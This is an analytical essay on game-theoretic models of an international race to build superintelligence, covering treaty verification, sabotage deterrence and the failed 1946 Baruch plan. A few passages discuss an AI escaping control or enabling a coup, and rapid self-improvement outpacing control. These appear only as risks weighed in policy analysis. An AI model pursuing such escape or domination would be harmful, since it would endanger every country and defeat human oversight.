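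The weaker state is the holdout here, although people often assume that the strongest state will be the hardest to persuade. By racing, the weaker state gains only 0.03 while the leader loses 0.43, so a small side payment from the leader may be enough to persuade it and leave both better off. The winner could also promise to share the benefits. The weaker state would pause too if the loser could count on about an eighth of the value of winning, but by the time the promise came due, the winner might be powerful enough to break it.

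The results are sensitive to how much depends on luck. Racing helps a state less when luck matters more, so raising uncertainty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for equal states to 0.8 and 2.2. With a gap of 0.2, the weaker state then joins a pause once C is above 1.6, so both states pause at C = 3.

This variable measures luck, because one of the states always wins in Roussel and colleagues' equations, but they describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. A chance that superintelligence is impossible would affect the choice differently, since both the prize and the danger might never exist.

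### How much depends on the assumptions

The leader's willingness to pause comes largely from how the model defines a pause. If both states pause, the leader keeps the same 88% chance of winning as in a race, and the danger disappears. Both states therefore do better if both pause than if both race, however small C is, so this definition rules out Deadlock.

A real leader might worry that a pause would let its rival catch up by copying its methods or building more computer chips. If a general pause made the two states equal and cut the leader's chance of winning from 88% to 50%, with everything else the same, the leader would join a pause only if C were above about 2.2. It would prefer a general race to a general pause if C were below about 1.7. Whether a leader should want a pause may therefore depend more on what happens to its lead than on how much it fears AI.

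The model also assumes that both states agree about C. Suppose instead that two equal states disagree, with one putting C at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever the other does. The more worried state would pause if the other did, but it would pause alone only if C were above 8.9, so it races too. Between equal rivals, one sceptical government can therefore be enough to start a race that the other does not want. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs for later work.

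Roussel and colleagues' 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%. In a survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome that bad, and respondents to an older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. A figure of 15% is reasonable given that range, but the surveys don't support it over other figures within the range. They also cover how advanced AI might turn out overall, while the model requires an estimate of how much danger racing adds compared with pausing.

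Lowering the risk to 5% raises the threshold for equal states to pause together from 1.6 to 2.9, but lowers the threshold for pausing alone from 8.9 to 5.2. The second threshold falls because the model ties speed to danger, so a racer taking a third of the risk also gets a third of the speed-up. If the racer kept its full speed-up at 5% risk, the thresholds would rise to about 6.8 for pausing together and 32 for pausing alone. Nobody knows how much speed a state gains for each bit of safety it gives up, and the case for pausing alone depends heavily on it.

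Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because people now take the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the international summit on AI safety that Britain hosted in 2023. This is some evidence that concern has grown, but most of it is about how likely a disaster is, not how bad a government thinks it would be compared with losing to a rival. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their affiliation does not affect the algebra, but it is a reason to look closely at the paper's choice of numbers.

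The model leaves out the option of continuing to develop AI but with more care, which governments may prefer to either of the two choices it includes. It also treats the decision as final. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a race that unfolds over time, a pause would make sense only until further safety work was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. RAND, an American research organisation, has modelled races that bring returns before the race ends.

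### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state should race whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival, but argue that both assumptions make racing more dangerous.

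If superintelligence would let its owner disarm every rival, those rivals have reason to attack the programme before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see few ways for the leading state to race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not attack if they did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and the leader would not need to beat them. The leader might try to hide its programme, but large data centres are hard to hide. Or the rivals might hold off because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be too close for the leader to slow down for safety.

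If an AI system could overwhelm the world's armies, an accident with it would be worse, and probably more likely. Such a system would probably need to have improved very quickly, since slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene. Rapid improvement leaves less time to work out how to control it.

Even a controlled system could harm the people of the winning country. Whoever ran it would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country, including the courts and legislature, and could use that advantage to stage a coup. Winning might not serve the national interest if it ended the country's democracy.

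Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, go further and argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and change one payoff at a time. The payoff numbers show only the order of preference.

| Payoff to each state | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
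| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Victory is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Even if racing becomes more dangerous when both states do it, the game remains a prisoner's dilemma, because a state still does better by racing alone than by joining a general halt. The game changes only if winning becomes less valuable or cooperation becomes more valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could perhaps have shown sooner that the game changes, because a lone racer can also lose control of its AI, which makes winning less valuable. They count that danger when both states race but not when only one does.

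Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that racing adds danger is stronger than their numbers. A developer tests an AI system partly to find out whether to stop, so testing is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. If racing makes AI progress twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and that it may help them with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly accept this but point out that laws and agreements between governments take time however good the AI is.

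Even in the last row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, a state does better by racing if its rival is certain to race. They take no position on what a state should do in that case, but they argue that no rival is certain to race and that starting to race makes a rival more likely to join in. As of July 2025, they thought the United States and China were not yet in a race to AGI, citing research that found no public evidence that China was pursuing such a race.

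A large enough prize can restore the prisoner's dilemma. The break-even calculation from the earlier example of a leading state also works for a state whose rival has stopped. If winning is worth G and catastrophe −D, compared with the present situation, the state would rather stop too when the chance of catastrophe is greater than G ÷ (G + D). This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

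This formula leaves out the harm from losing the race because a state cannot lose to a rival that has really stopped. Fear of losing gives a state a reason to demand proof that its rival has stopped, but once it has that proof, only the prize gives it a reason to build. Fear matters more in the model by Roussel and colleagues because a rival that pauses in that model may still win the race.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states want safety and have little interest in conquest, which makes G small. A government that hoped to dominate the world would put G higher. So would a government impressed by the medical breakthroughs and economic growth that ITIF expects from advanced AI, but only if it thought a safer, slower programme would delay them a lot. Still, few governments would openly say that being first was worth even a tenth as much as their country's survival. Governments are more likely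 to disagree about p, and one that thinks p is well below 1% has little reason to stop.

In a trust dilemma, each state also has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will do the same, so Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal states with C at 3 would each need to put that chance at about 48% before holding back.

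### Could a winner really dominate its rivals?

Winning the race would be worth much less if the winner could not use its AI to defeat other powerful states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that having the best AI would be enough, because a decisive strategic advantage might require AI many generations ahead of anyone else's. A rival could prevent such a lead by stealing the leader's model or using its outputs to train a similar one. On a five-level scale of computer security, AI companies generally reach only the second or third level, and stopping the most capable states requires the fifth. If theft failed, a rival could sabotage the leader's data centres or fire missiles at them.

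Aschenbrenner would reply that AI systems doing AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one before rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to dominate anyone. That risk makes victory less likely but does not rule it out.

James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) that even a very large lead in AI would not be decisive against a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, a country's safety depended on the size of its army and economy compared with those of its enemies. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7% as many people as the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. By the same reasoning, a country whose economy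 grew enormously because of AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

To escape this limit, a state would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them in flight. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation nobody could rehearse realistically. If it required 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, everything would work only 37% of the time. The defender could make the task harder with decoys and protect its command systems from hacking by disconnecting them from outside networks.

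A missile shield would face similar difficulties. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon also points out that a brilliant weapon design has no military use until people have built factories, produced the weapon and trained an army to use it.

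Fearon's case is strongest on attempts to conquer a nuclear power. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, as most countries are, or help a nuclear state take territory that mattered less to its nuclear-armed rival. His argument would also fail if an AI system could control the minds of a country's leaders, though he finds that idea fanciful. Much of his case is a judgement about what is practical, which is less reliable for systems far more capable than any he can examine. Still, someone who expects a decisive advantage should be able to explain how a state would get past these obstacles, rather than just suppose that a superintelligence would find a way.

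If Fearon is even partly right, a pause becomes easier. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, lowering W from 1 to 0.7 cuts the threshold for equal states to pause together from 1.6 to 0.8. When the states are unequal, the weaker one has less to fear from the leader winning and less to gain from winning itself, so with a gap of 0.2 its threshold falls from 3.6 to 2.2. At C = 3, it would then join the leader in pausing without a side payment.

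However, W and C may not be independent. An AI system too weak to defeat a nuclear power might also be too weak to destroy every country if it escaped control, in which case anyone who doubts the prize should also fear the accident less. But nuclear weapons deter a state because it has cities to lose. An uncontrolled AI system would have none, so it might be able to destroy every country even if no state could use it to defeat a nuclear power. Fearon offers no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves. He worries more about terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and he thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing that.

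Contributors to the same volume also disagree about whether racing quickly is dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that states are most likely to misjudge one another during a long period when nobody knows what a rival's AI can do, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is the problem, because competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument holds only if competitors stay open about their progress, which seems unlikely when each is trying to win, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to encourage secrecy.

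Another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that governments act on what they believe AI can do, and they may be mistaken. A government that believed a rival's AI was about to make its nuclear weapons useless might attack the rival's data centres, even if Fearon was right that no AI could do this.

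## Can restraint between rivals last?

Rival states usually deal with each other for decades, so a state that breaks a promise this year may suffer for it next year. This gives each state a reason to keep agreements that no court will enforce.

### Why repetition helps

Suppose two states play a prisoner's dilemma every year, with the ranks in the earlier table as yearly payoffs: 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both press on, and 4 to a state that presses on alone. Each announces that it will hold back until the other cheats, then press on for good. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

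If each state values next year at 90% of this year, holding back for good brings 3 a year, worth 30 in total. Cheating brings 4 this year and 2 a year after that, worth 22. Both states therefore keep the agreement, although each would cheat if they met only once. A milder strategy, tit for tat, copies whatever the other side did last time. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives the example of a state that may leave a rival's spy satellites alone because it doesn't want to lose its own.

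The threat works only if states care enough about the future. In this example, a state would cheat if it valued next year less than half as much as this year. There must also be no known final year. If both states know that the tenth year is the last, neither has anything to lose by cheating then. Since each expects the other to cheat in year ten whatever happens in year nine, neither has anything to lose by cheating in year nine either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the agreement fails from the start.

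### When one win ends the game

A country that gains a decisive strategic advantage by cheating can't be punished afterwards. Suppose cheating in the example also brings a 30% chance of such an advantage, worth 60 to the winner. Cheating is then worth 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 22 = 33.4, which is more than the 30 from keeping the agreement. Cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of winning outright is above about 21%.

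Extinction also ends the game, but whether the risk of it encourages or discourages cheating depends on where the danger comes from. If trying to win carries a chance of just over 10% of killing everyone, the value of trying drops back below 30 and the agreement holds again. If the danger exists whatever the two states do, it weakens the agreement, because a state that may not exist in ten years has less to fear from ten years of punishment. States also learn whom to trust by making small bargains and surviving the ones that fail, which they can't do if the failure causes extinction.

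### A long future makes the terms harder to settle

Most writers on cooperation assumed that a longer future only helps. Fearon pointed out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them. In his model, two states choose between two agreements. Both prefer either agreement to none, but each favors a different one, so each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. Until one does, neither gets the benefits of an agreement.

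A state that expects to live under a treaty for fifty years has more to lose by cheating on it, but it also has more to gain by holding out for better terms. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount future benefits by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the states settle within a year 63% of the time, and his equations give an average delay of one year. If leaders discounted future benefits by only 2% a year, the average delay would be five years.

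Patience has the opposite effect on enforcement. Let an agreement pay a state z a year, let cheating pay it a year until the other side finds out, and let the breakdown that follows cost it c a year. If it discounts the future at rate r, it will keep the agreement as long as the other side would discover cheating within

(1 ÷ r) × ln((a + c) ÷ (a − z)) years.

With z = 0.5, c = 1 and r = 10%, the agreement survives a delay of almost seven years in detecting cheating if cheating yields 2 a year. If it yields 20, the other side must find out within about nine months, and if it yields 100, within about eight weeks. An agreement over a technology that might bring dominance therefore needs much faster detection than one over fishing quotas.

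Bargaining also favours whichever state suffers less without an agreement, because it can wait longer. If it pushes for very lopsided terms, though, the other state has more reason to cheat later. A leader in AI might want a treaty that freezes its lead, while the state behind it might want to catch up before signing. Both could hold out for years even while agreeing that a treaty was urgent.

Case studies of negotiations fit Fearon's account fairly well. Governments often get stuck on who should concede, and fear of cheating is a lesser concern. But he warns that this evidence may mislead, since governments seldom negotiate seriously over agreements they doubt they can enforce. His result also depends partly on allowing only two possible deals. When states can offer compromises, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience causes delay.

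Fearon's reasoning suggests that a two-year limit on AI development would be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one, because less would depend on the exact terms. But each state would have less to lose by cheating as the limit neared its end.

### How RAND modelled the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equal states that each choose between a careful pace and a faster one that neglects safety. The state that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B. If only one state hurries, the careful state still comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either hurries, both lose c because of the added danger.

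When the states choose only once, a state that hurries against a careful rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. If coming first is worth A and coming second is worth B, the state gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, the loss from the danger that hurrying creates, and in a trust dilemma if it is smaller. With invented figures of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 16, so the states are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is 6 and a trust dilemma if c is 20.

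In this model, a state always wants to hurry if its rival does, because one hurried programme is enough to create the full danger. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a sufficiently worried state may pause even if its rival doesn't, because its own caution lowers the risk.

Abraham and colleagues then extended their model over a series of rounds. AGI has the same chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, both states earn something from ordinary progress in AI. Suppose that each round is a year and that these earnings are the same as in the repeated game above, with hurrying in place of pressing on. Suppose also that c is still 6 and that both states follow a grim trigger.

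A state that cheats then loses 6 from the danger, plus 1 for each further year it can expect before AGI arrives. It gains 16 times the chance that AGI arrives this year, plus 2 times the chance that it doesn't.

| Chance that AGI arrives each year | Cost of cheating | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 |

The agreement holds if the yearly chance of AGI is below about 40%. Two states that would race if they had to choose only once can therefore hold back for a long time, if they think AGI is some way off. But the chance may rise as the technology improves, and Abraham and colleagues leave that possibility for later work. A state that expects the agreement to collapse in three years has less reason to keep it now.

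The result also requires both states to earn more before AGI when both are careful than when both hurry. This could be true if rushed products caused accidents that turned the public against AI. If faster development brought both countries faster growth, repetition would give them another reason to race. In the model, hurrying helps a state reach AGI first but doesn't make AGI arrive any sooner, which probably makes restraint look easier than it is.

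A later RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China as players in a game who can sabotage each other. In a single round, each does best by sabotaging the other, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as do powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first. Repetition can do this when a state expects to grow weaker, because it then has a reason to act while it still can. Root finds that cooperation against the spread of AGI could become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

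### Choosing a speed

States can also slow down without stopping. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each can choose any speed from zero to a maximum of one and change it at any time. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI so that safety work can catch up. They suggest in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't develop this.

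Safety work advances at its own speed, g, which is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety work can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster may happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrink at rate β for each unit of its rival's.

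Profits grow by α − β a year if both firms race and by g(α − β) if both pace themselves to match safety, so racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to yearly growth. When the risk beyond the safety limit is constant, both firms prefer pacing if the yearly hazard is at least that large. With g at 0.5 and α − β at 0.10, racing gives 10% growth and pacing gives 5%, so the cutoff is a hazard of 5% a year.

A firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens needs a stronger reason to slow down. Its rival's progress will cut into its profits anyway, so it gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth by slowing down. If α is 0.20, the second cutoff is 10%. The table shows the three regions for these figures. The last column gives the longest delay in seeing a rival's progress at which pacing can last, calculated from the paper's equations with future profits discounted at 15% a year.

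| Yearly hazard | Stable if progress is visible | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing only | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | About 2 years |
| 8% | Racing or pacing | About 8 years |
| 12% | Pacing only | Any delay |

At 6% or 8%, the firms are in a trust dilemma. Both would be better off if both paced, but if each expects the other to race, neither can get that result by slowing down alone. They need a way to change both expectations at once.

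When firms can hide their progress, mutual restraint can stop being an equilibrium. A firm that secretly runs at full speed builds a lead before its rival notices, and the rival can't erase that lead by racing. With a hazard of 6% and a three-year delay before the rival notices, both firms would still prefer mutual restraint, yet each would cheat. When progress is hidden, racing also remains an equilibrium at every level of hazard, even 12%.

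Delays of several years are probably much longer than states could accept. In this model, a lead brings higher profits but never final victory, whereas a government that feared a rival's decisive advantage would want to know within months or weeks.

Pacing also depends on how far the technology is already ahead of safety. If the gap is too wide, firms lose more than they gain by waiting for safety to catch up, so they keep racing. Faster safety research, with g raised from 0.5 to 0.8, lowers the two cutoffs from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, so firms would pace themselves at much lower levels of danger.

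### When it is dangerous to know a rival's strength

Openness doesn't always make a race safer. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that differ in research capability and choose how much speed to give up for safety. It compares a race in which each state knows only its own capability with one in which each also knows its rival's.

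If luck plays a large part, the open race is safer, because states that are far apart can see the gap and have less reason to cut corners. If even a small lead nearly guarantees victory, as in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the open race is more dangerous, because close rivals sacrifice safety to get ahead. In the main simulation, where capability ran from 0 to 1.44, the open race became the more dangerous one at roughly the point where a lead of 0.2 in the race gave a state a 77% chance of winning. The safest case was one in which neither state knew even its own capability, so neither could tell whether cutting corners would help.

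Openness seems most useful early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. As the uncertainty shrank, the work became secret and more hurried.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can cause harm. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But the American total passed 1,000 by 1965, and most of that growth came after Washington had learned that it was not behind, which weakens the example. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile race with Sputnik, the Soviet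 satellite that showed everyone in October 1957 how close the space race was. The United States launched its own satellite four months later.

These findings need not conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness, because the players in the two models use information differently. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each state chooses once, so it can use what it learns only to decide how hard to race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other's moves, so seeing a rival's progress lets them enforce restraint. Governments that publish their AI capabilities without any agreement to slow down may therefore make a close race worse.

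### What inspectors would have to find

A limit on the size of training runs is probably the easiest promise to check. The largest runs need huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and big data centres are hard to hide. But an inspector who finds a data centre still has to work out whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a forbidden system. Better algorithms could also let a state do more with fewer chips, so a safe limit might become too loose within a year.

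To verify a limit on capability, inspectors would have to test a developer's unreleased systems and be sure they had seen its best one. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, cheating means taking resources away from safety. That would be even harder to detect, because inspectors would need to know how researchers spend their time.

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 generally call for deep access to AI systems or the companies that build them. Abraham and colleagues describe schemes like Cold War arms control, with penalties for cheating and a global consortium that would have real-time access to the most advanced systems. They argue that states will cooperate only if able to check on each other, but they leave the methods to other researchers. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to report progress before release, which would shorten the delay in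 their model. Neither paper offers evidence that inspectors could catch a government determined to hide a programme. Evaluators can report only on the laboratories that let them in, and states may fear that inspectors will steal secrets, much as they did over nuclear inspection in 1946.

False alarms can also end an agreement. If inspectors wrongly report cheating in 5% of years, and the states respond to any report by permanently ending cooperation (a "grim trigger"), the agreement has only a 60% chance of lasting ten years even if nobody cheats. A shorter punishment would let the states recover from mistakes, but it would also deter cheating less.

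Rewards can make an agreement easier to keep. *The IAEA Solution*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models a pact in which the lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leading state shares other discoveries in return. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they don't build bombs. The pact needs no outside enforcer, since the leading state can stop sharing if the other cheats, but it still has to detect the cheating.

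### Threatening sabotage

If one state could win for good, its rivals would have to punish it before it won. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose deterrence by sabotage. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate others through superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to disable the project, perhaps by hacking it or, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres.

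Sabotage can deter cheating without succeeding every time. In the earlier example, cheating was the better choice because it gave a state a 30% chance of winning outright. If rivals could stop half of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, that chance would fall to 15%, cheating would be worth 27.7, and the state would do better to keep the agreement. The threat of sabotage also requires no goodwill between rivals, unlike a treaty.

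States that threaten to attack a rival's AI data centres need to know when to act. The same data centres could be training a medical system or a weapon, and a state that waits for proof may wait too long. The threat may also be hard to believe. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, so the developer might gamble that nobody would dare. If its rivals did mean to attack, they would want to do it early, before the developer could hide its computers or defend them better, but that is also when they would know least about what it was building.

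Root's results add to these doubts, because the states in that model get stuck sabotaging each other when both would prefer to cooperate. Mazarr's essay for a RAND project, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience could make restraint easier, since a country that can withstand a rival's breakthrough has less need to strike first. But governments would still have to believe one another's assurances, so this approach also depends on verification.

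A threat of sabotage restrains only a state whose rivals can reach its computers. The United States and China might deter each other this way, but most countries could do little to threaten either.

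## Why did the great powers keep the bomb?

Nuclear weapons are the hardest historical test of the argument from shared survival. Leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing have all said that nobody could win a nuclear war, yet all three governments still have nuclear weapons. The most serious attempt to abolish them came in 1946, when only the United States had any.

In June 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, told a new United Nations commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He offered to give up the American monopoly on the bomb in stages. Williams (2005), in a history for the Carnegie Endowment, calls his plan revolutionary. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

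### Who had to go first

The plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power agency. Its scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspections alone would not stop countries from making bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the advisers proposed that a UN body own the world's uranium mines and do all the work that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still run power stations on fuel the UN body supplied.

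In case the system broke down, the advisers wanted the UN body to spread its plants among several countries, so that each side would have some within reach and nobody would get a long head start. The advisers also thought chemists could "denature" reactor fuel to make it very hard to use in a bomb, but other scientists soon pointed out that this was impractical.

Baruch made the plan tougher before presenting it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

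| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard | UN ownership of mines and dangerous plants | UN ownership of dangerous plants, with private mining | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| Early steps | Countries share information and hand over plants in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | All bombs destroyed within three months |
| American bombs | Given up at the end | Given up at the end | Given up at the start |
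| If a country cheats | Other countries have plants nearby | "Swift and sure" punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own law, with the veto kept |

All three plans would have left no country with atomic bombs, so the order of the steps mattered most. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its atomic resources first, while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans then pulled out, they would have lost little and learned a lot. Henry Wallace, President Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Gromyko's order was just as lopsided, because the United States would have to destroy its only advantage within three months and then trust a country that let in no inspectors.

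Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the veto in atomic matters. Critics such as Acheson thought this was pointless because the only real penalty for a great power that broke the treaty would be war, and the others could fight without a UN vote.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, haggling continued until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the body Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted.

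### Why both sides refused

American officials weighed international control against a long monopoly on the bomb. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. He thought the United States and its allies could control nearly all the good uranium. The American army was also shrinking quickly, and officials saw the bomb as the only way to protect Europe from the much larger Soviet army. Zaidi and Dafoe find that few officials looked more than about ten years ahead, so they gave little weight to a distant arms race.

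Groves was wrong by about sixteen years. He was hard to contradict because he controlled the secret information. Even the military did not know how many bombs it had. A January 1946 war plan assumed 196, when the real number was about seven.

Stalin weighed international control against having his own bomb. Historians think he committed fully to building one after August 1945 and did not especially fear the weapon or an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

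The Soviet government also had reason to fear inspectors, who would learn where its atomic plants were. Several American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. Bertrand Russell, who later wrote the manifesto urging governments to renounce war, also did for a time. He wanted the United States to threaten war as part of a plan for world peace, and one listener remembered him calling for an actual nuclear attack. The United States had neither the will nor the means to attack. By the end of 1947 it had 13 bombs and little idea where to drop them, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied much of Europe in response.

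Zaidi and Dafoe think this conflict over inspections was nearly impossible to resolve. Inspectors who saw enough to reassure the Americans would also see enough to guide an American attack.

The two governments were closer to Deadlock than to a trust dilemma, since each preferred failure to any agreement that the other would accept. Both were partly mistaken about what would follow if the talks failed. Better information might have made the Americans more generous, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that it would have saved the talks, because each of several obstacles was enough to make them fail. They think success would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or two sides of roughly equal strength that could disarm in equal steps. They admit that this is one case and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

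### Consensus among the great powers

Nathan Sears, whose idea of existential security came up earlier, used his doctoral dissertation to look for a general explanation of such failures. He defended it in October 2022, according to a tribute by Lecavalier and Stiles (2023). It is about macrosecuritization, which means getting states to treat a danger to all humanity as a security emergency that justifies extraordinary measures. Macrosecuritization succeeds only if states go beyond speeches about the end of the world and take extraordinary action to protect humankind.

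Sears compared three cases: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and artificial intelligence since 2014. He concluded that the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or compete. No world government can act for humanity, so the most powerful states have to do it together. They can describe the danger as a threat to humankind or as a threat from a rival, and when the second description prevails, they fear the rival more than the catastrophe.

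In Sears's theory, which description prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, which groups inside each country have influence, and what leaders believe. The events of 1946 fit the theory on all three points. The United States had a monopoly it was bound to lose. Groves had more influence than the scientists who wanted international control. Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required extraordinary measures, and Stalin apparently was not persuaded at all.

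The main finding is partly circular, because great powers that take extraordinary action together have almost by definition reached a consensus. Most of the explanation must therefore come from the three underlying conditions, and three cases are too few to show which condition matters most. Rivalry also does not always prevent cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War.

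Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024) argue in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* that modern states assume they will last indefinitely. A warning that humanity might end contradicts this assumption, and it often comes with demands to change the whole system of sovereign states. Officials therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov find this tendency in the atomic talks of the 1940s and in climate negotiations between 1987 and 1992. The tendency is hard to distinguish from ordinary self-interest, though, because an official who wanted the bomb for other reasons would also have said that the world could live with it.

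### How the bomb became hard to remove

The failure of 1946 doesn't explain why states kept nuclear weapons after the danger became obvious. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, addresses this question. The author's summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons.

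The first reason is the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easiest to control when people know least about the harm it may do. By the time they know more, institutions have come to depend on it. In 1946 the United States had only a handful of bombs, but serious people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. By 1959 few people doubted the danger, but the two superpowers had more than 10,000 bombs, along with alliances, armed services and war plans that relied on them.

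The second reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but the worst possible war much more destructive. That war probably won't happen in any given year, so a government can leave the problem to its successors, who can do the same. The people alive now get most of the benefit of deterrence, while later generations and other countries bear most of the expected harm. Keeping the bomb may therefore be a reasonable selfish gamble for each generation, even if deterrence is certain to fail eventually.

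Surveys suggest most people don't reason so coldly. Many Americans and Russians thought a nuclear war might well kill them, but few named it among their country's most serious problems. They thought it was far in the future and that they could do nothing about it.

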